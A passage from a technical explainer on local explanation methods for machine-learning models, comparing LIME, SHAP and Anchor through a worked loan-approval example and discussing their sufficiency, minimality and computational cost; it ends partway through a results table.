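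Later work extended the theory to text and images. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for the coefficients of words and found that the explanations make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and elementary shape detectors. For smooth models, the score of a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

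### Repairs

A survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 LIME variants and sorts the problems these variants address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Two of the variants choose the kernel width automatically. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stable explanations against a close fit, and Kernel-LIME adjusts the width while fitting the surrogate. BayLIME replaces the regression with a Bayesian one, which can use prior knowledge to make the scores more stable.

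Other variants use nonlinear models. QLIME fits a quadratic model, LIMEtree uses regression trees, and BMB-LIME uses a set of joined curves to follow a bent boundary between two predictions. HF-LIME, a newer method from *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, had significantly lower prediction errors than LIME across all the datasets and classifiers in its tests. These changes have not removed the need for tuning. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists the kernel width, the distance measure and the way of making copies as sensitive settings.

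The survey's five categories do not include sufficiency or minimality. Its evaluation criteria include compactness, but that refers to the number of elements in an explanation. A user can make any LIME explanation more compact by lowering K.

### Why the selected features need not be minimal

The size of a minimal sufficient set depends on the model and the instance. The loan applicant needs two features, while the pit viper in the earlier example needs six. LIME's K, however, is fixed in advance. If K is too small, no set of K features is sufficient, and if it is too large, LIME may include redundant features.

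LIME selects features for their contribution to the fit, so choosing the right K does not solve the problem. With equal weights and all four features, the linear model explains 64% of the variance in the bank's decisions. The right K is 2, because the applicant's minimal sufficient set is income and debt. This is the only sufficient pair, but it is among the worst-fitting ones, explaining only 18% of the variance. The named guarantor and any one of the other three features explain 45%. LIME might choose the named guarantor and income, but the bank refuses 10% of applicants who share those two values. If LIME chooses the two guarantor features instead, the share refused among applicants with the same values is 75%.

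A close fit doesn't guarantee sufficiency either. A bank might refuse 99% of applicants but approve the one whose result needs explaining. A linear model that always predicts refusal then has an average squared error of only 0.01 when all copies have equal weight, even though it uses no features and gets that applicant's result wrong.

Koriche and colleagues rule out this failure by requiring the linear model to match the original model's output exactly at the instance. LIME does not require this. For the loan applicant, the four-feature model with equal weights predicts 0.85, but the bank's output is 1.

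With this requirement, Koriche and colleagues prove a bound that links fit to sufficiency. They define the relevance error of an explanation as the average squared difference between the original model's outputs for the instance and for inputs that match it on every feature the linear model uses. They scale it so that, for a classifier, it equals the share of those inputs that receive a different prediction. The relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the error of the linear fit, where k is the maximum number of non-zero coefficients and σ controls how tightly the copies cluster around the instance. If all copies are equally likely, σ is 0 and the factor is 2^k. With two coefficients, a fit error of 5% then guarantees a relevance error of at most 20%. With seven, the factor is 128, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

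In their experiments, LIME sometimes fitted the original model more closely than their two methods did, because it did not have to match the model's output at the instance. Their methods consistently had lower relevance errors. But they also take k as given, and a low relevance error still allows exceptions, so they don't guarantee a minimal sufficient set.

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that people could understand and that reflected the model's behaviour near the instance, a property they call local fidelity. They argue that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful. They were not trying to find a minimal explanation.

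Such an explanation can be useful even if the words it highlights are not sufficient to fix the prediction, as an example in the LIME paper shows. A text classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. These findings showed that the classifier relied on accidental patterns in the dataset.

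Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that one can estimate the surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled copies and report it to the user, or use it to choose between a linear model and another kind. For the loan applicant, the user could tell from a reported fit of 64% that the linear summary is rough, but not that the top-ranked feature had nothing to do with the approval.

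## SHAP: estimating Shapley values

LIME's linear model predicts 0.85 for the loan applicant, although the bank's output is 1. SHAP also explains a prediction as a sum of scores, but its scores and base value always add up to the output being explained. For this applicant, the base value is 0.55, the share of all applicants that the bank approves, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.45 among four features. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the contributors.

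### Averaging over orders

Suppose we learn the applicant's features one at a time and, after each one, compute the approval rate among applicants who share the values learned so far. This rate is the average v(S) from the earlier section on sampling, where S is the set of known features. A feature's contribution is the change in v(S) when it is added to S, which depends on the features already in S.

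| Order in which the features become known | Income | Low debt | Guarantor named | Guarantor insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, named, insolvent | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Named, insolvent, income, debt | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Insolvent, named, debt, income | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.108 | −0.225 |

Every row adds up to 0.45. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so the last row contains the applicant's exact SHAP scores.

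Many orders give the same contribution, because only the set of earlier features matters and not their sequence. One can therefore write the average as a sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With four features, it is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each set of one or two features, and 1/4 for the set of all three others.

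Learning about the named guarantor before any other feature raises the approval rate from 0.55 to 0.85, which contributes 0.30 × 1/4 = 0.075. Learning about it when only income or only debt is known raises the rate from 0.70 to 0.90, and these two cases together contribute 0.40 × 1/12 = 0.033. In every other case it changes nothing, because either income and debt have already settled the approval or the guarantor's insolvency has ruled out the second route to approval. The guarantor's Shapley value is therefore 0.108.

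### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that add up one score per feature, including LIME's, and ask for three properties.

- **Local accuracy:** the base value plus the scores equals the model's output for the instance.
- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the instance gets a score of zero. For tables this has little effect, since every column has a value.
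- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

They prove that only the Shapley values have all three properties. The proof adapts a result from game theory that H. Peyton Young published in 1985. LIME's usual settings do not give Shapley values, so its scores must violate local accuracy or consistency. For the loan applicant's prediction of 0.85, they violate local accuracy.

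The theorem holds for a given v but doesn't determine which v to use. When features are correlated, independent and conditional draws each give a unique set of Shapley values, and the two sets can differ. The three properties also don't guarantee sufficiency, because they only constrain how the scores divide a total and how they respond to changes in the model.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. In one story, three men together earn $1 for each question that the best of them answers correctly. They answer five, four and none correctly, so their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man gets $2 because he adds $4 in the half of the orders where he comes before the first man, and nothing in the others. The answers of 52 participants, and of 30 more who read a story about symptoms, agreed much more closely with SHAP than with its competitors.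 Both stories had only two or three contributors, and the participants knew the rule that determined the outcome.

### Kernel SHAP

The formula runs over every set of features, but Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted linear regression gives the same scores. Their method, Kernel SHAP, uses the form of LIME's regression without the penalty and with a different weighting. Each row of the regression is a set S, its target is v(S), and its weight is

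π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, which forces the linear model to match both the base value and the model's output exactly. In practice, the software builds these two constraints into the regression.

With four features, each set of one or three has weight 1/4 and each set of two has weight 1/8. LIME's kernel favours copies that share most of the instance's values. The Shapley kernel gives equally high weight to sets that keep almost everything and sets that keep almost nothing, because these show most clearly what a single feature does, either alone or when added last.

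The regression's coefficients are the exact Shapley values if it includes all sets, and estimates if it includes only some. Suppose the budget covers only the base value, the full set and the eight sets of one or three features. The regression then gives 0.275 for income, 0.275 for debt, 0.10 for the named guarantor and −0.20 for the insolvent one. All four scores are slightly wrong, but the constraint still makes them add up to exactly 0.45, so a user can't check an estimate by adding up the scores.

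The result of a run therefore depends on several steps, each exact only under its own condition.

| Step | Exact if |
|---|---|
| Turning v into scores by the Shapley formula | Always |
| Drawing missing values without regard to the known ones | The features are independent |
| Averaging over background rows | The background is the whole population of interest |
| Replacing that average with one run on average values | The model is also linear |
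| Fitting the regression to some of the sets | The missing sets would not change the fit |

The uniqueness theorem covers only the first row. The other rows are approximations that Lundberg and Lee adopt to make the calculation feasible, and the user has to judge how much each one matters.

### The number of model runs

Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, note that an exact calculation needs v for all 2^M sets, even with Kernel SHAP, which only chooses the most informative sets to evaluate first. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 sets, so an exact explanation using 100 background rows per set takes about 105 million model runs.

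An older approach, Shapley sampling, draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution across them. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For the insolvent guarantor, individual contributions range from −0.60 to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so 100 random orders give a standard error of about 0.019 around the true score of −0.225, and 10,000 orders reduce it to 0.0019. Lundberg and Lee compared Shapley sampling with Kernel SHAP on two decision trees, one using all of its 10 features and the other using 3 out of 100, making 200 estimates for each number of model runs. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs to reach a given accuracy.

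Pelegrina and colleagues reduce the number of model runs further by assuming that features interact at most in pairs. This assumption lowers the number of unknowns from 2^M to M(M + 1)/2, or 210 for twenty features, and in their experiments the estimates needed fewer runs. The loan classifier does not satisfy the assumption, because the effect of income depends on both debt and whether the guarantor route is open.

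Text requires more runs of the model. To explain a language model's output, one can treat each word of the prompt as a feature and run the model with some words blanked out. Even with a single filler for missing words instead of 100 background rows, 1,000 random orders of a 100-word prompt take about 99,000 runs. Grouping the prompt into ten phrases reduces the number of sets to 1,024, few enough for an exact calculation, but each score then applies to a whole phrase, and the reader can't tell which word in it mattered.

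In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) ran SHAP's sampling version on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. SHAP took 281 seconds per image on average, even though they had reduced the training data from which it sampled.

### When exact scores are feasible

Some models allow shortcuts that avoid going through all the sets. If the model is linear and the features are independent, the score of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between the instance's value and the average value, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

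In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that whenever the features are independent, computing exact SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's expected output. The scores add up to the output for the instance minus the expected output, so subtracting their sum from the instance's output gives the expected output. They also proved the converse, that a fast method for computing expected outputs gives a fast method for computing the scores, despite the 2^M sets in the formula.

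The expected output of a decision tree is easy to compute by summing over its leaves, so computing exact SHAP scores for a tree takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, computing these scores is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

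*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) extended the positive result to a class of Boolean circuits that can be exponentially smaller than decision trees. The class includes the kind of decision diagram that Shih and colleagues compile, so a bank that had compiled its classifier could compute exact SHAP scores from the diagram in time polynomial in its size.

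*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that exact scores with independent draws take polynomial time to compute for tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, that predict a number, but are intractable for ensembles that classify, even if the features are independent. An ensemble that predicts a number adds up the outputs of its trees, and a feature's Shapley value for the sum is the sum of its Shapley values for the trees, so one can treat each tree separately. A classifier compares the total with a threshold, so its Shapley values are no longer the sums of those for its trees. The same paper proves intractability for several kinds of neural network.

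Correlated features also make exact scores harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing them is #P-hard when the population is the rows of a dataset and v(S) is the average over rows that share the instance's values on S. However, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) show in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* that exact scores remain tractable for decision trees if each feature depends on the others only through a chain, as in a Markov model.

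These results matter for Tree SHAP, the version for decision trees that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. The software offers two ways of computing v(S). The first takes v(S) as an average over a set of background rows and computes the exact Shapley values of that average, without sampling any sets. The second needs no background rows. When it reaches a check on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

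The second way is exact for independent features but not for correlated ones. In the earlier example, where the bank records a guarantor as solvent only if the applicant has named one, v should be 1 when solvency is the only known feature. The algorithm gives 0.625, the same value as independent draws. It follows both branches at the check for a guarantor, so it counts impossible applicants who named no guarantor but have a solvent one. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no change to the algorithm can make it compute the exact conditional scores in polynomial time.

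### Exact scores and sufficient sets

Neither of the loan applicant's two guarantor features belongs to a minimal sufficient set, yet their exact scores are 0.108 and −0.225. More sampling would only bring the estimates closer to these non-zero values.

A reader might hope to recover the minimal set by discarding low scores. For this applicant, a cut-off of 0.25 works, because it keeps only income and debt. But take the second applicant from the section on LIME, who differs only in having a solvent guarantor. The exact scores are 0.181 for the named guarantor, 0.106 each for income and debt, and 0.056 for solvency. No cut-off produces either of this applicant's minimal sufficient sets, {stable income, low debt} and {guarantor named, guarantor solvent}:

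- A cut-off of 0.15 leaves only the named guarantor, which is not sufficient, since the bank still refuses 15% of applicants who name one.
- A cut-off of 0.08 adds income and debt. The set is now sufficient, but the guarantor is redundant.
- A cut-off of 0.05 keeps all four features, two of which are redundant.

The ranking puts the guarantor first because having one raises the approval rate most on average, and the guarantor's solvency last because most guarantors are solvent anyway. Yet a minimal set that contains either feature must contain both. A list with one number per feature does not show which features are sufficient in combination.

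### The dispute over relevance

Some critics argue that Shapley scores can mislead people about which features matter. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that even exact Shapley values can assign importance to irrelevant features. Earlier work had not examined this problem closely because it almost always used approximations.

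Létoffé and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has two binary features and all four inputs are equally likely. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. The instance being explained has both features equal to 1.

Fixing the first feature guarantees the output, so it is the only relevant one. The average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with the first feature known, 1.25 with the second known, and 1 with both. The first feature contributes +0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The second contributes +0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The second feature therefore gets all the credit, although it cannot affect the output as long as the first keeps its value. *Rigorous Explainability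 by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that changing the two outputs for a first feature of 0 can give the second feature any score while the first stays at zero.

The loan classifier can produce a similar reversal. Suppose that 90% of applicants, rather than half, name a guarantor. The classifier and the first applicant stay the same, but the base value rises to 0.79. The scores become 0.25 each for income and debt, 0.022 for naming a guarantor and −0.312 for the guarantor's insolvency. The insolvency now has the largest score in absolute terms, although it had no bearing on the approval.

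Marques-Silva reports how often this happens across all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, with every input equally likely. In 99.7% of the functions, at least one instance has an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one instance, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature has the largest score for at least one instance. These percentages are high partly because a function is counted even if only one of its sixteen instances is affected. Of the roughly one million instances, at most 10% have an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one, and 0.16% have an irrelevant feature ranked first. For small Boolean functions, then, non-zero scores for irrelevant features are normal, but seriously wrong rankings are much less common.

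Huang and Marques-Silva respond to several objections in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). One is that other definitions of Shapley values, such as those that take missing values from a single reference input, might behave better. Their first experiments suggested that these are even worse. Another is that the counterexamples are too simple. They answer that exact scores are infeasible to compute for most complex classifiers, and that they also found misleading scores on publicly available classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues also describe cases in which the model's output is a continuous function of its inputs.

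In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang argue that a large negative score is not always evidence against the prediction. In their example, an irrelevant feature has such a score but plays no part in producing or changing the prediction.

The best reply to the critics is that Lundberg and Lee set out to explain the change from the expected output to the actual one, and each score is a share of that change. Someone who knows only that an applicant's guarantor is insolvent should lower the estimated chance of approval from 55% to 25%, and the score of −0.225 reflects this accurately. If nearly everyone names a guarantor, having an insolvent one is a greater disadvantage compared with other applicants, so it is reasonable for the score to grow in magnitude. On this reading, the counterexamples show that two definitions of importance differ.

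This justifies how the scores are calculated, but not how people often read them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to classifiers before SHAP, and Marques-Silva quotes their 2010 paper for the claim that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The claim is true if "influence" means changing v(S) for at least one set S, but not if it means helping to determine this particular prediction, which is how an applicant would probably understand it. Any non-zero score for the guarantor would mislead an applicant who asks why the bank approved the loan, but not a bank that wants to know how the applicant compares with others.

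### Corrected scores

The critics blame the choice of v, not the Shapley formula, and since 2024 they have proposed replacing v. An early compromise changed only the output that SHAP averages, using 1 if an input gets the same prediction as the instance and 0 otherwise. With this change, renumbering a classifier's classes no longer changes the scores, but Marques-Silva notes that the other problems remain for classifiers with two classes.

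The full correction drops the averages:

vₐ(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise.

A feature then contributes only in the orders where adding it makes the set sufficient. Létoffé and colleagues report that with this vₐ, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The two loan applicants now receive the following scores.

| | Income | Low debt | Guarantor named | Guarantor's solvency |
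|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant (guarantor insolvent), SHAP | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.108 | −0.225 |
| First applicant, corrected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second applicant (guarantor solvent), SHAP | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.181 | 0.056 |
| Second applicant, corrected | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first applicant's corrected scores identify the minimal sufficient set, and they would stay the same if more people named guarantors. The second applicant's scores show that all four features are relevant, but not that income is paired with debt and the guarantor with solvency. So even corrected scores don't identify a minimal set in general. Corrected scores also can't be negative, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. They therefore no longer show that the first applicant's guarantor counted against approval.

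*Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how to measure each fact's responsibility for the answer to a database query, also addresses this dispute. It suggests that another family of measures derived from the Shapley value might avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

Corrected scores take a lot of computation because each value of vₐ requires testing sufficiency over the whole feature space. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) concludes that the new functions are at least as hard to compute as those in earlier studies of SHAP's complexity. Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the exact corrected scores, even for the restricted models whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time.

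In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) therefore propose estimating the scores with their tool nuSHAP. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient set, but it tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. In their experiments, they set the tool so that each estimated score had at least a 98.5% probability of being within 0.0015 of its true value. By the usual normal approximation, this takes up to about 660,000 random orders. These orders need no further model runs, because the tool reuses the outputs already recorded for the sample.

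In the experiments, nuSHAP reused SHAP's sampled inputs, which averaged about 64 per explanation on two small datasets and 68,000 on Adult, a census dataset. The two tools often ranked features very differently, but they estimate different quantities, so the disagreement does not measure SHAP's estimation error.

The error bound of 0.0015 applies to scores defined by the sample. Suppose nuSHAP has a random sample of 100 loan applicants. If 2.5% of all applicants have a stable income, high debt and a named but insolvent guarantor, the sample has an 8% chance of containing none of them. In that case, nuSHAP would classify {stable income, guarantor named} as sufficient and give the first applicant's guarantor a positive score, no matter how many orders it drew.

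## Anchor: searching for a short rule

Like nuSHAP, Anchor uses a sample of inputs to test whether a set of features is enough for the prediction. It reports one such set as a rule instead of combining many tests into scores. It also allows exceptions, so with the usual settings a rule qualifies if the model gives the instance's prediction to at least 95% of the altered copies that satisfy the rule.

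### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of conditions that the instance x satisfies. When Anchor draws copies z that satisfy A from its perturbation distribution, the sampling scheme described earlier, the rule's precision is the share of them that the model f classifies in the same way as x:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

Its coverage is the share of copies that satisfy the rule when Anchor draws them without fixing anything:

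cov(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough:

maximize cov(A), subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the required precision, set to 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk of error, set to 0.05. A rule's precision is a fixed number, but Anchor can only estimate it from samples. The outer probability therefore refers to the random choice of samples, and a rule should pass only if the samples support a precision of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence.

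For the loan applicant, who has a stable income, low debt and a named but insolvent guarantor, we can calculate both quantities exactly.

| Rule for "approve" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.55 | 1 |
| Stable income | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Low debt | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Guarantor named | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Guarantor insolvent | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Guarantor named, stable income | 0.90 | 0.25 |
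| Guarantor named, low debt | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Stable income, low debt | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Stable income, low debt, guarantor named | 1.00 | 0.125 |

Only rules that contain both stable income and low debt reach a precision of 0.95, and of these, the rule with just those two conditions has the greatest coverage. The exact solution to Anchor's problem is therefore this applicant's minimal sufficient set.

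Anchor originally searched for a short rule rather than a widely applicable one. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a workshop paper that introduced an early version of the method, minimized the number of conditions, using length as a proxy for the reader's effort. Shorter rules usually cover more inputs, but not always. For example, "guarantor insolvent" has one condition and applies to 20% of applicants, while "stable income and low debt" has two and applies to 25%.

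### Adding one condition at a time

The number of possible rules doubles with every feature, so Anchor can't test them all. The simplest version of its search is greedy and starts with an empty rule. At each step, it forms one candidate for each condition it could add, estimates the precision of every candidate, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. It stops when the rule meets the precision requirement.

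For the loan applicant, the greedy search goes as follows:

1. The best single condition is "guarantor named", with a precision of 0.85.
2. Adding stable income or low debt raises the precision to 0.90, while adding "guarantor insolvent" lowers it to 0.25. Suppose the search picks stable income.
3. Adding low debt raises the precision to 1, and the search stops.

The result is "if the applicant names a guarantor, has a stable income and has low debt, then approve". The guarantor condition is redundant, but a greedy search never removes a condition, so it never tests income and debt without the guarantor. The rule covers 12.5% of applicants, half as many as the minimal rule.

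Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the greedy search can't reverse a poor choice, because it keeps only one rule at a time, and that it doesn't take coverage into account. They used a wider search for all their published examples. However, the open-source library Alibi keeps one rule at a time by default in its version of Anchor for tables, according to Seldon's reference page *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular module*.

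### Deciding which rule to sample next

Each step of the search has to compare the precision of several candidates, and every copy requires one run of the model. If Anchor drew the same number of copies for every candidate, it would waste most of them on rules clearly worse than the current best.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat the comparison as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine, and drawing a copy that satisfies the rule is a pull of its lever. The pull pays out if the model makes the same prediction for the copy as for the instance. Anchor tries to find the machine with the highest payout rate in as few pulls as possible.

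It uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of every candidate and repeats these steps:

1. Find the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
2. Find the challenger, which is the candidate with the highest upper bound among the rest.
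3. If the challenger's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, stop and return the leader.
4. Otherwise, draw one more copy for each of the two and update their bounds.

The bounds rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the model gives the original prediction for a share p of n copies, the bounds are the lowest and highest values of q for which n × kl(p, q) ≤ β, where β sets the level of confidence. For a single bound on one rule, with a fixed number of copies and a 5% risk of error, β is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

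If the samples in the first step of the loan search happen to match the true rates, the bank has approved 34 of 40 copies with a named guarantor and 28 of 40 with a stable income. The guarantor's lower bound is 0.68 and income's upper bound is 0.85. The gap of 0.17 is larger than the tolerance of 0.1 that Ribeiro and colleagues use, so sampling continues. After 100 copies each, the bounds are 0.75 and 0.80, which is close enough for the algorithm to choose the guarantor. "Guarantor insolvent" drops out much earlier because its upper bound quickly falls below those of the other candidates.

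The actual algorithm needs more copies than this because it compares several rules and checks the bounds repeatedly, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. In Seldon's code for Alibi, β grows with the number of features and the number of rounds. With four features and a 5% risk, β is 12.7 in the first round, so the same comparison needs more than four times as many copies.

The tolerance is necessary because candidates can tie. In the second step, adding income and adding debt both give a precision of exactly 0.90, so sampling could never separate them. Ribeiro and colleagues note that separating two close candidates can take very many samples, and they suggest a larger ε or δ, or a cap on the number of samples.

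Anchor must still check whether the chosen rule reaches the threshold τ. If τ lies between the rule's two bounds, Anchor keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above τ or the upper bound falls below it. With β at 3, a rule passes after 59 copies without an exception. The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, which are wider for rates near 0 or 1. At the same confidence, a simple Hoeffding bound would need 600 copies without an exception.

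### Beam search

To reduce the risk of an early mistake, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the B best rules at each step instead of one. This is called a beam search, and they set B to 10. Each round has three stages:

1. Extend every rule in the beam by one condition in every possible way. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no greater than that of the best valid rule so far, because adding conditions can never increase coverage.
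2. Use a version of KL-LUCB that finds the best B candidates instead of the best one.
3. Check which of these B rules meet the precision requirement, and remember the one with the greatest coverage.

The search ends when no candidates are left and returns the valid rule with the greatest coverage among those it found. A greedy search stops at the first valid rule, but a beam search continues in case a longer rule covers more inputs.

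With a beam of 10, the search finds the minimal rule for the loan applicant. There are only four single conditions and six pairs, so the beam holds all of them, including income with debt. That pair has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. Every rule with three conditions has a coverage of at most 0.125, so the search has no candidates left and ends.

The search succeeds here because the beam is wide enough to keep every rule. Suppose instead the application form has room for ten guarantors, and one solvency check covers them all. The bank approves if income is stable and debt is low, or if the applicant names at least one guarantor and passes the check. 5% of applicants fill in each guarantor field, independently of the other fields, and 80% pass the check. The applicant has a stable income, low debt and all ten guarantors, but fails the check.

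Each of the ten guarantor conditions then has a precision of 0.85, compared with 0.66 for income and for debt, so they fill the beam and push out income and debt. Every later rule in the beam contains a guarantor, so the search can't reach the rule "stable income and low debt". The rule it returns includes income, debt and at least one redundant guarantor, and it covers at most 1.25% of applicants instead of 25%. A beam of 12 would have kept income and debt, but a form with more guarantor fields would push them out again. With any fixed beam width, the search can miss a minimal rule if its conditions individually have lower precision than others.

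### What the guarantee covers

Anchor's probabilistic guarantee has two parts. The search accepts a final rule only if it can establish from the samples, with confidence 1 − δ, that the rule's precision is at least τ. At each step of the search, the chosen rule's precision is also within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Both parts refer to precision under the perturbation distribution, so they may not hold for inputs drawn in another way.

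The second part applies to each step separately, so in a three-step greedy search with δ at 0.05, the chance that at least one choice falls outside the tolerance can be as high as 15%. A choice within the tolerance can also be wrong, since the search can accept a rule with a precision of 0.76 in place of one with 0.85.

The guarantee doesn't establish sufficiency, because a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions. If 95% of guarantors were solvent instead of 80%, the precision of "guarantor named" would rise to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.9625, above the threshold. No other single condition reaches 0.95, and no rule with two or more conditions covers as many applicants. Anchor would therefore return "if the applicant names a guarantor, then approve". An exhaustive search using the exact precision of every rule would return the same rule.

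The rule is wrong as an explanation of this applicant's approval. The applicant is one of the few people with an insolvent guarantor, and these people are the exceptions to the rule. If the applicant's debt had been high, the bank would have refused the application despite the named guarantor.

This also shows that adding a true fact about the instance can make an anchor fail, whereas a sufficient set remains sufficient whatever one adds to it. The rule "guarantor named" is valid, with a precision of 0.9625, but adding "guarantor insolvent" lowers the precision to 0.25.

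Two anchors can contradict each other. In the example with 95% solvent guarantors, the bank refuses an applicant who has an unstable income, low debt and a named but insolvent guarantor. Anchor explains the refusal with the rule "if income is unstable and the guarantor is insolvent, then refuse". But the first applicant's rule, "if the applicant names a guarantor, then approve", also applies to this person. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because anchors are so precise, and they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold. Sufficient sets for different predictions can never apply to the same input, since the model would then have to give it two predictions.

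The guarantee also does not exclude redundant conditions or promise the shortest rule. An exact solution to the optimization problem would contain no condition whose removal increases coverage while keeping enough precision. But the greedy and beam searches only approximate that solution, and neither the precision requirement nor the tolerance ε limits how far they fall short.

Ribeiro and colleagues guarantee that the search ends, because in the worst case it can return the rule that fixes every feature of the instance, which has a precision of 1. But if a table's numerical columns are sorted into ranges, even that rule may fall below the precision threshold, since two rows in the same ranges can receive different predictions. According to Seldon's *anchor tabular*, Alibi then returns the rule with the greatest coverage, even though it doesn't meet the threshold.

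### Rules for loans, incomes and re-arrests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchor on three tables, which recorded whether people in a census had incomes above or below $50,000, whether people released from prison were re-arrested, and whether loans from the website Lending Club turned out badly. They published example rules for their boosted-tree models.

Two of the rules concern loans. One predicts a bad loan if the borrower's FICO score, a common American credit score, is at most 649. The other predicts a good loan if the score is between 649 and 699 and the amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. The paper concludes that the score is enough by itself at the extremes, but that the model also uses the loan amount for scores in between. "Enough" means a precision of at least 0.95, so up to 5% of the sampled loans with a score of at most 649 could still get the opposite prediction.

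One of the re-arrest rules predicts re-arrest for a man who is black and unmarried, has one to five prior offences, and did not commit a crime against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. A reader can draw that conclusion even if some conditions in the rule are unnecessary, although a redundant race condition could make the model seem to rely on race when it does not.

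The researchers compared Anchor with LIME by simulating users who see one explanation and then predict the model's output for new cases. The Anchor user predicts only if the rule applies. One LIME user applies the linear explanation to every case. A second LIME user predicts only if the linear explanation gives a probability above a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the test cases until this user was as precise as the Anchor user. The table shows the average results in percent.

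| Data | Model | Precision, Anchor | Precision, LIME on every case | Coverage, Anchor | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income | Boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income | Neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
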